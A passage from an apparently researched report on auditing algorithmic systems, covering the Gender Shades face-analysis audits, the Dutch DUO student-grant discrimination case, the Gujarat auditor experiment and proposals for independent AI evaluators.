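Auditors can't compare groups if nobody recorded who belongs to them. In Barcelona, 24 per cent of records lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5 per cent the country of origin. Bounds like those for New York's hiring tools can show how much the missing data might matter, but they can't replace it. The developers of the child-welfare model deliberately left out indigenous status, presumably to prevent bias. Indigenous children still received higher risk scores, and the omission only made the difference harder to monitor. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, which seems a sensible compromise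 if the agency can keep that data away from caseworkers and the model.

Organisations can also influence a result by choosing which data to give the auditor. Barcelona Activa cooperated with its auditor, but an agency with more to hide might have refused. Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't help much if the company then picks the records. An auditor should therefore specify the period and population before asking for data, and draw the sample independently.

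An organisation that knows how it will be measured may improve the number without helping anyone. The child-welfare agency could raise its detection rate from 73 to 100 per cent by issuing an alert for every child, which would make the alerts useless. Reporting false alarms alongside detections prevents this. Test accounts have a similar weakness, because a platform that can recognise and ban them could also show them a cleaner feed. Mosnar and colleagues don't report that TikTok did this, but auditors have good reason to keep some tests unannounced.

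Some harms take years to appear. The Swedish researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, then had to wait for cancers that screening had missed to appear, and published the main result in January 2026. Earlier measures, such as the number of cancers found at screening, don't show how many the radiologists missed.

An auditor needs many trials to detect rare failures, so a clean record can be less reassuring than it sounds. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance of 3,000 uses without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 3,000 clean trials let an auditor say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit is about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that passed all 3,000 trials could still fail in nearly 1,000 of its next million uses.

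The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of the same question count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The rule also assumes that the auditor would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked. Drug safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials involved people over 80, the limit for them is 3/60, or 5 per cent.

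For the gravest harms, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. To show that a driverless car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive it about 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that existing test fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough before release. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

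### When documents are the better evidence

An auditor has to examine the precautions when nobody can wait for the outcome. If a system might cause a disaster once in ten million uses, a month without one is almost no evidence that the system is safe. Records of who can shut it down, and of whether staff have practised doing so, are more informative. Auditors also have to examine precautions before launch, when there are no real outcomes to measure.

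Process review can also find problems that statistics would miss or only hint at. TalentClue's search screen shows that analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, but half a million records couldn't show whether an analyst had used those filters. Documents can also show what data a model uses or whether its developers left a group out of training. For very small groups, reviewing individual cases may reveal more than a ratio would.

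Better records would also improve the next outcome test. If Barcelona Activa logged its analysts' search terms and filters, and TalentClue reported which candidates each search left out, a later auditor could begin to tell whether the software or the analysts' decisions put women at a disadvantage.

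## When have audit findings led to change?

A clear test result leads to change only if someone with power over the system acts on it, as Amsterdam's welfare official did after the Smart Check pilot. Two other cases have unusually full records of what happened after an audit. In the first, three companies improved their commercial face analysis software within about six months of a test. The second was an investigation of fraud checks on Dutch students, and the government is still repaying those students.

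### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which called its product Face++. The researchers had the same black-box access as any developer. Some common test sets contained as few as 5 per cent darker-skinned people, so they built their own from photographs of members of parliament, of whom 46 per cent had darker skin and 45 per cent were women. This let them calculate a separate error rate for each combination of skin type and gender. According to the figures in AI News, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misjudged the gender of 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women.

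The researchers then disclosed their findings much as security experts disclose flaws in someone's software. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper without company names, so that each had time to respond. In February 2018 they published the study, Gender Shades, with the names included.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

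| | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. Error rates for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1 per cent.

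The audit probably contributed to these improvements. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, which made it harder to tune a product to the test, although the paper contained enough information to rebuild the set. The biggest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group the study had drawn attention to. But that group also had the most room for improvement, so general progress in the technology might have produced a similar pattern.

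Amazon and Kairos aren't a proper control group. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so their products may have stayed the same or improved from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first study. The comparison fits the view that companies fix the problems an audit attributes to them, but it can't show how much of the named companies' improvement would have happened without the audit.

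The repair was also narrow, since it applied to guessing someone's gender. Checking whether two photographs show the same person is a different task, and it matters more when police look for a suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms on this second task and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

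Even on the original task, the size of the improvement depended on who measured it. The follow-up found an error rate of 17 per cent for darker-skinned women, but IBM reported 3.5 per cent because it counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. IBM's effort to fix the problem also raised a problem of consent, because it assembled a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

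The larger changes came later and had more than one cause. During the protests against racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until the United States had a federal law on the technology. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades in letters to companies and federal agencies, so it was part of the pressure. But the original test only compared error rates, and many of the protesters would have objected to police using face recognition even if those rates had been equal.

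### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO, the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives more to students who live away from their parents. The difference is now about €2,300 a year, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. Some students claim the higher grant while living with their parents. From 2012 DUO decided whom to check using a simple formula that gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived close to their parents. Staff worked down the list from the highest score, looked into each student's circumstances and chose whom to visit at home.

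The formula used neither nationality nor machine learning, so a reviewer who only read the list of inputs might have found nothing wrong. But DUO had received warnings, including an official complaint in 2021 from a student who believed it had picked him out because of his Turkish background. DUO did nothing about the complaint until the broadcaster NOS asked in 2023, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023).

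In June 2023 NOS and other news organisations reported that students with a migration background were facing far more checks than others. In the court cases they examined, 97 per cent of the students had such a background. What followed took nearly three years:

| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | The education minister, after the press reports | DUO stopped using the risk score and began to check students at random |
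| March 2024 | The minister, after two outside investigations | The government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised |
| October 2024 | A court | It excluded evidence from one of the checks |
| November 2024 | The government | It decided to cancel about 10,000 students' fines and repayment demands |
| April 2026 | The government | It accepted liability for the harm and announced compensation |

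The harmful practice therefore ended before any auditor had reported, but the auditors established what had gone wrong and how badly. The minister had hired the accounting firm PwC, and DUO had hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit. PwC had no data on students' origins, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It found that students in neighbourhoods with a high share faced more checks than the risk score alone would explain. It also found that nobody had justified the criteria when DUO introduced them, and that officials had not dealt properly with warnings between 2010 and 2022, as the Dutch Ministry of Education (2024) told parliament.

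Algorithm Audit later obtained figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students from the national statistics office. Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch descent to get a "high risk" label, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Staff then chose whom to visit, selecting students with a migration background 6.2 times as often as the rest. An audit of the formula alone would have missed how the staff's choices increased the disparity.

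DUO caught more students with a non-European background claiming too much. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* attributes this mainly to the extra checks. If 10 per cent of students cheat in each of two equally large groups, and inspectors visit 600 students from the first group and 100 from the second, they will catch about 60 and 10. An agency that looked only at those caught would conclude that the first group cheats six times as much.

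DUO could have discovered much of this earlier. It had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and when investigators later analysed them, they found that age and type of education predicted misuse too poorly to justify including them in the formula. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. DUO could have tested the criteria this way without knowing students' origins.

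Detecting the discrimination itself was harder without data on origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for such cases. The software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which risk labels vary most. It then tests on fresh data whether the group with the most "high risk" labels differs from everyone else by more than chance. It identified a group whose members were more likely to be in vocational education, to live near their parents and to be 15 to 18 or 25 to 50 years old.

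Most of these characteristics already raised the score under DUO's formula, so the software largely reproduced that formula. Someone still had to ask who tends to live near their parents. A 2020 report from the statistics office could have answered that question. It showed that the adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to home on average. The method is useful for complicated models whose rules nobody can read, but DUO's rule was easy to read and the problem was that nobody had asked about it.

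Random checks removed the discrimination from the selection, but the minister pointed out that they find less misuse than a well-designed risk score would, and that inspectors visit more honest students for each dishonest one they catch. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education's progress report *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), DUO still selects students at random but has begun to ask some for a document such as a rental contract, which is less intrusive than a home visit. DUO is also developing a new risk score, but says it does not have enough reliable data to validate one.

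### How often do audits have consequences?

These two cases are unusual. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They conclude that concrete results, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a ban, are "fairly uncommon". They give no percentage, partly because an academic audit's effects are rarely visible when the audit is published. Their definition of impact was broad and included press coverage of a neglected harm.

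Researchers have found that audit work done outside universities had the most consequences. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, helped to stop an algorithm that set school-leavers' exam grades and another that the Home Office used to sort visa applications. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities. Investigations by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing advertisements.

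Few academic authors seem to have aimed for results like these. Only 14 per cent of the abstracts of studies that audited a product or algorithm mentioned accountability, and the authors rarely demanded a specific change. Birhane and colleagues think that an audit's outcome depends more on its target, its demands and how auditors present the findings than on the technical details, whether it takes place before or after launch, or whether insiders or outsiders carry it out. Audits that name a company and specify what it should do are harder to ignore than general warnings about a technology.

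Auditors have far more tools for measurement than for communicating their findings or advocating for change. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI auditing, from checklists to software, and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners. Almost half of the tools help auditors choose or manage standards, and about 120 help them analyse a system's performance. Only 14 support advocacy, and two help auditors communicate their results.

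This imbalance may make the problem look worse than it is, because campaigners need contacts and persistence more than special software to reach a minister. But some practitioners described obstacles that better software wouldn't remove. One said companies usually give access to people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. If so, the auditors with the best evidence will often be the least inclined to press for change.

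Companies can also invite criticism. Twitter let the public look for harms in its image-cropping algorithm through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report software flaws. Outsiders may notice harms that a company's staff would miss, but the company still decides which reports to act on.

### Why success stories mislead

Audits that change something attract follow-up studies, news stories and awards, while a report that a company ignores is soon forgotten. Suppose 100 audits find a serious problem and five lead to a repair. If researchers write case studies of those five and of five of the failures, readers will see a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 5. Birhane and colleagues' high opinion of journalism may partly reflect this selection bias, since they chose two of the most prominent newsrooms. A newsroom that tests an algorithm and finds nothing wrong also has less reason to publish.

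An audit's effect is also hard to isolate when a company faces other pressure to change. HireVue, whose hiring tools some New York employers use, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue later stopped analysing applicants' faces, but it announced the change only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue had also decided what the audit covered, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the findings. The complaint may well explain more of the change than the audit does.

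The order of events is clearer in the Dutch case, where press coverage alone was enough to make the minister stop using the risk score. It is less certain that press reports alone would have led the government to cancel 10,000 penalties. The auditors' figures made it very difficult to argue that the reporters had found only a few unlucky students.

A repaired system can also pass the test while the underlying problem remains, as the NIST results suggest for face recognition. A follow-up audit should therefore use new test data and at least one related task that the first audit didn't cover.

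Neither Birhane and colleagues nor Ojewale and colleagues compare audited systems with similar unaudited ones, so they can't estimate how much difference audits make. Researchers could estimate this with an experiment in which they test 40 similar products, name a randomly chosen 20 in public, and test all 40 again a year later. If the named products improved by 10 percentage points and the others by 7, publicity would account for only about 3 points. However, the researchers would be keeping quiet about 20 products they knew to be faulty. They could reduce this harm by informing all 40 companies privately at the start and publishing the second half of the names a few months after the first. The experiment would then measure the effect of publicity on top of private notice, which is arguably more useful to know.

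### From finding to change

*Can AI be Accountable?* describes accountability as a relationship with a "forum", such as a regulator or a group of citizens. The forum must be able to ask for information, discuss the answer and impose a sanction. The main ways that audit findings lead to change differ in which of these powers they provide.

| Route | Can it force disclosure? | Possible sanction | Main weakness |
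|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | No | Embarrassment, lost customers | Many vendors are unknown to the public |
| Regulator | Often | Fines, orders to change | Depends on staff and political will |
| Court | Yes, once there is a case | Orders, damages, excluded evidence | Slow, and someone must sue |
| Procurement | Yes, before the contract | No sale | The buyer must know what to ask |
| Legal duty to repair or stop | Depends on the law | Withdrawal of the system | Someone must define failure |

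Publicity works fastest, and Buolamwini and Gebru used it well by naming three competitors at once. Each company could expect customers to notice if it alone didn't improve. A company that sells welfare software to a few dozen local governments has much less to fear from a newspaper article, although its clients may worry about their own reputations.

Regulators have stronger powers but don't always use them to examine systems. The UK's data protection authority fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. Yet Birhane and colleagues observe that regulators' audits tend to be "procedural rather than substantive", so a regulator may be able to stop a harmful system but never measure whether it is harmful. The Dutch data protection authority went further and, according to DataGuidance, found that DUO had based its risk criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

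The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* explains that the Dutch court ruled DUO had obtained its evidence against a student unlawfully because the selection process discriminated. The ruling applied only to that case, but DUO had selected thousands of other students in the same way, and two weeks later the government decided to cancel all the penalties.

Buyers can demand tests before they sign a contract, when the seller most wants to please them. Makers of networking equipment have their products tested at a University of New Hampshire laboratory because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that didn't work with other devices. But a hiring tool's faults are much harder to notice, and the people it harms aren't the ones who bought it. A public agency could partly address these problems by writing an outcome test and a right to cancel into its contracts.

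All these routes depend on someone deciding to apply pressure. Pressure would be less necessary if the law required employers to repair or withdraw a system after a bad result, just as a car that fails inspection must stay off the road until it is fixed. That rule works for cars because inspectors have an agreed list of faults, which New York's hiring law lacks. A fixed threshold for impact ratios would force more changes, but some would be mistakes, because low ratios can arise by chance. A reasonable compromise would be to require employers to investigate a low ratio, and to withdraw the system only if they can't explain or correct the ratio.

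### The liability problem

In April 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) accepted that the state was liable for the harm done by the checks. DUO will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of about 10,000 students who were penalised, and €500 to each of about 12,000 who were only visited. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks* reports that a further €61 million was set aside to repay the penalties.

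Some of that money will go to students who did cheat, because the government treats all the evidence from the checks as unlawfully obtained. In a parliamentary motion, Boomsma (2026) accepted that people wrongly accused of fraud deserve compensation but objected to the plan as unjust.

A cautious lawyer could advise an organisation not to investigate, because others could use the report against it. In a private company, a written finding can show rejected applicants that they have a claim and serve as evidence in court that managers knew about the problem. Policies, by contrast, tend to help an organisation in court, as Krieger and colleagues found in the United States. An organisation that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to write policies and avoid measurements, which makes its checks likely to be documentary.

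Avoiding measurement is risky, however, because harm accumulates undetected. DUO used the risk score for about eleven and a half years. If it had analysed its first random sample promptly and stopped at the end of 2014, it would have avoided roughly three-quarters of the visits, assuming they were spread evenly over time.

Whether a company saves money by not auditing depends on the chance that an outsider exposes the problem. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its hiring tool discriminates unlawfully. An audit costs 1. If it confirms the problem, the company spends 2 on repairs and rejected applicants use the report to win 8. If the company doesn't audit, a discriminatory tool costs it 20, but only if an outsider exposes it. Auditing costs 1 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 6 on average. Not auditing costs 0.5 × 20 × *p* = 10*p*, where *p* is the chance of exposure, so the company saves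 money by auditing only if *p* is above 60 per cent.

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a company from claims over problems that it finds and fixes itself. In the example, the average cost of looking falls to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the company should look if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. This is a big improvement, but a company that expects almost no outside scrutiny still has no financial reason to look. People whom the tool has already rejected also lose their claims. A narrower safe harbour could cancel fines but leave victims' claims alone, though this would weaken the incentive. Legislators also use the term for rules that protect outside researchers from retaliation. Those rules make exposure more likely, so the two kinds of safe harbour would work best together.

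Another remedy is legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's confidential advice out of court. A company that asks its lawyers to run the audit may be more willing to look for serious problems and discuss them frankly, which may lead to more repairs. But outsiders can't learn whether the audit was any good or whether the company acted on it. Luminos.Law, a US firm that audits AI systems, advertises much of its work as "privileged and confidential", and Birhane and colleagues could not establish what effect the firm's private audits had.

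Mandatory disclosure, by contrast, requires every company to test its system and publish the result. A company then can't protect itself by not testing, and one that would have tested anyway is no longer singled out for a bad result. But companies still have a reason to choose the least demanding test the law allows or, like several New York employers, to keep the result private anyway. To make disclosure work, lawmakers have to specify the test in detail and require companies to file every result with someone who will read it.

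Secrecy and missing records also make it harder to put things right. DUO knows whom it visited after 2012 and can send those students an offer. Between 2009 and 2012, it tried out the risk score on up to 4,000 other students, but its records of them are incomplete, so these students will have to find out about the scheme and come forward themselves.

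## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the auditor?

X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, and HireVue decided what its own audit would cover. Both companies could do this because they were their auditors' customers. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, though that doesn't prove that auditors are lenient. The best evidence that they are, and that different rules can largely prevent it, comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

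### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Plants hired and paid the auditors themselves, often for less than it cost to take the required measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The scheme was strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

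In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), four economists worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
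2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

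Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured emissions at a sample of the plants that were under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' emissions in both groups.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | Readings within the limit when re-measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
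| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old rules, misreporting was worst for particulates. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, when 59 per cent did. They reported most readings as just below the limit, so that plants would pass without their readings looking suspiciously low.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't have come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

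Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the overall difference, and capping those readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over it. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Honest reporting therefore gave the dirtiest plants the strongest reason to cut pollution.

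The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had its own effect. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no supervision can keep the money without reporting more accurately, and an auditor whom plants still choose can profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone occasionally re-measures the pollution.

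Even a 20 per cent chance of re-measurement makes repeated falsification risky. An auditor who falsified one reading would avoid re-measurement 80 per cent of the time. If each reading were selected independently, an auditor who falsified ten would avoid re-measurement on all of them only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰).

The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors. The new rules also did not solve the problem of plants avoiding audits altogether. In both years, around 30 per cent of plants in the study submitted no report, with no significant difference between the groups.

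### Would it work for AI?

Employers in New York and platforms in the European Union choose and pay their auditors much as the Gujarat plants did, so their auditors have a similar incentive. But the re-measurement used in Gujarat would be difficult to copy. Smokestack readings have an agreed unit and a legal limit, and two honest people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, whereas honest auditors of a hiring tool can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different data, cut-offs and comparison groups. If a second auditor disagreed with the first, a regulator couldn't tell whether the first had been dishonest or had only used another method. Auditors who were paid for agreeing with the second auditor might then choose whichever method they expected that auditor to use.

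Re-measuring should work better where the rules fix the method. In New York, a checker who asked for the original records and repeated the calculation would have caught the audit that used random scores. But whether a platform has done enough to protect elections is a matter of judgment, so a second auditor can only offer another opinion.

AI systems also change faster than the chimneys audited in Gujarat, so the company would have to keep the version that the auditor tested. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. Forty-two firms took part in the first year in Gujarat, while a regulator of the most advanced AI models might have only a handful of candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn about a client.

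Even if all this worked, honest reports might not reduce harm. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but an employer in New York can publish a terrible impact ratio and keep using the tool.

### Company accounts, garment factories and breast implants

Other industries offer weaker evidence about cause, but their auditors' tasks are in some ways closer to AI auditing because they require more judgement. For example, Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

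The main reform of company auditing added outside inspection but let clients keep choosing and paying their auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, could compare auditors who were open to inspection with auditors who were not, all working for foreign companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence is less conclusive than a random experiment, but it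 suggests that checking auditors improves their work even when clients still pay them.

Inspection hasn't made company audits reliable. In 2023, the board's staff found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

Auditors can also game inspections. KPMG hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and revised its records for some of them. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. A rule that restricts moves between auditors and their clients would not have stopped KPMG from getting the lists, because these employees came from the board.

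Brands that buy from factories abroad often rely on private inspectors to report on working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit or when the same inspector had visited before. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, or consisted only of men. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run than others, so payment may not explain the whole difference. The result on training suggests that even independent auditors can miss violations if they are poorly trained.

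In an earlier study of US plants covered by the Clean Air Act, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep voluntary promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Plants with a poor record, which most need checking, were less likely to keep them. This weakens the case that private checks can replace a regulator.

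A factory fire in Karachi shows what a certifier can miss. In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory under SA8000, a standard for good working conditions, but left the inspection to a local subcontractor. A few weeks later a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but an inspector should still have noticed the exits and windows.

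The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP paid to assess it, reviewed PIP's quality system and announced its visits in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The European Union changed its medical device rules the same year, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

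Cases like these become famous because people were hurt, so they can't show how often certifiers miss something serious. PIP also deceived its auditor, but an unannounced visit or a test of the silicone would have made the fraud much harder to hide, whoever had paid for the check.

### Remedies proposed for AI

Proposals to make AI auditors more independent range from disclosure, which costs little, to a new public body that would change who pays them.

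More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. The letter asks that no developer own, govern or do other significant business with an evaluator, and that no evaluator accept payment that depends on its findings. It also asks evaluators to disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest.

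Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, still leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These are weaknesses in the rules, not evidence that an evaluator has softened a report. Some would be easy to fix, for instance by asking about job offers.

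Disclosure alone may even backfire. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate.

An auditor who hopes for a job with a client may want to please it well before getting an offer. US law already requires a cooling-off period in financial auditing. An accounting firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI would make qualified auditors harder to find, because few people understand advanced models and many of them have worked for a developer.

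Some proposals would fund AI evaluators with pooled or public money. Many of these organisations are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that companies currently either evaluate their own systems or choose who does, and proposes a new body to handle accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. The think tank interface wants the European Union and its member states to support the market for AI evaluation through grants and competitions.

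A pool is the closest of these proposals to what worked in Gujarat, provided that someone other than the company chooses the auditor, because a company that paid into the pool but picked its own auditor could still reward leniency. New York could, for example, charge a fee to every employer that uses a hiring tool, assign the auditors at random and repeat one in five of their calculations.

Paying for audits with public money or donations can also create conflicts of interest. A government may not want to hear that its welfare software is unfair, and a donor may own shares in an AI company.

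**Accreditation.** The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which examines whether turning AI assurance into a profession would help, finds that the work remains fragmented and largely ad hoc. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the UK government, lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. Accreditation could help with quality and skills, and the factory study suggests that training matters. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified and had the right degrees when they filed false reports, so accreditation can't be relied on to make auditors honest.

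Desai asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in an article about the White House's accord with AI companies. Evidence from Gujarat and the PCAOB arguably makes inspecting the auditors the most promising remedy, and a regulator could adopt it without changing who pays them. But the inspectors need to repeat some of the auditors' work, because only confirming that an auditor has a conflict-of-interest policy adds a second documentary check.

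### The case for auditors whom the company pays

Companies often argue, with some justification, that an auditor they have chosen will see more and understand it better. An employee or regular contractor knows where the data is and which engineer to ask. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that developers also hire outside assessors for expertise or capacity they lack. A close working relationship is useful in such cases because the assessor is helping to design a test rather than judging the company.

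Research on accounting gives the argument some support. *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) looked at companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors were more likely to have missed the warning signs in their early years with a client. This seems to conflict with the factory study, in which returning inspectors reported fewer violations. Perhaps an accounting firm learns more about a complicated business over time, while an individual inspector who returns to a factory gets to know its managers. If so, it would make sense to rotate the people more often than the firm. US law does roughly this for company accounts by requiring the lead partner to change every five years.

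But access doesn't have to depend on payment. The assigned auditors in Gujarat could enter plants that hadn't chosen them because the law required the audit. Access also doesn't guarantee a thorough audit, as EY's work on Facebook showed. When access depends on the company's goodwill, as Bak-Coleman notes, an evaluator may worry that it won't be invited back after a critical report. A comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* explains that Redwood, an AI safety research group, doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". A firm that earns most of its income from such work would have more to lose.

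Another defence of the present system is that an auditor with a famous name has a lot to lose. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed as a result. Duflo and colleagues also found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. But Andersen approved Enron's books despite the risk to its reputation. Reputation also works only if outsiders eventually learn that an audit was wrong. Enron's bankruptcy exposed Andersen's failure, but applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool may never learn that it was biased.

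### What California and Virginia require

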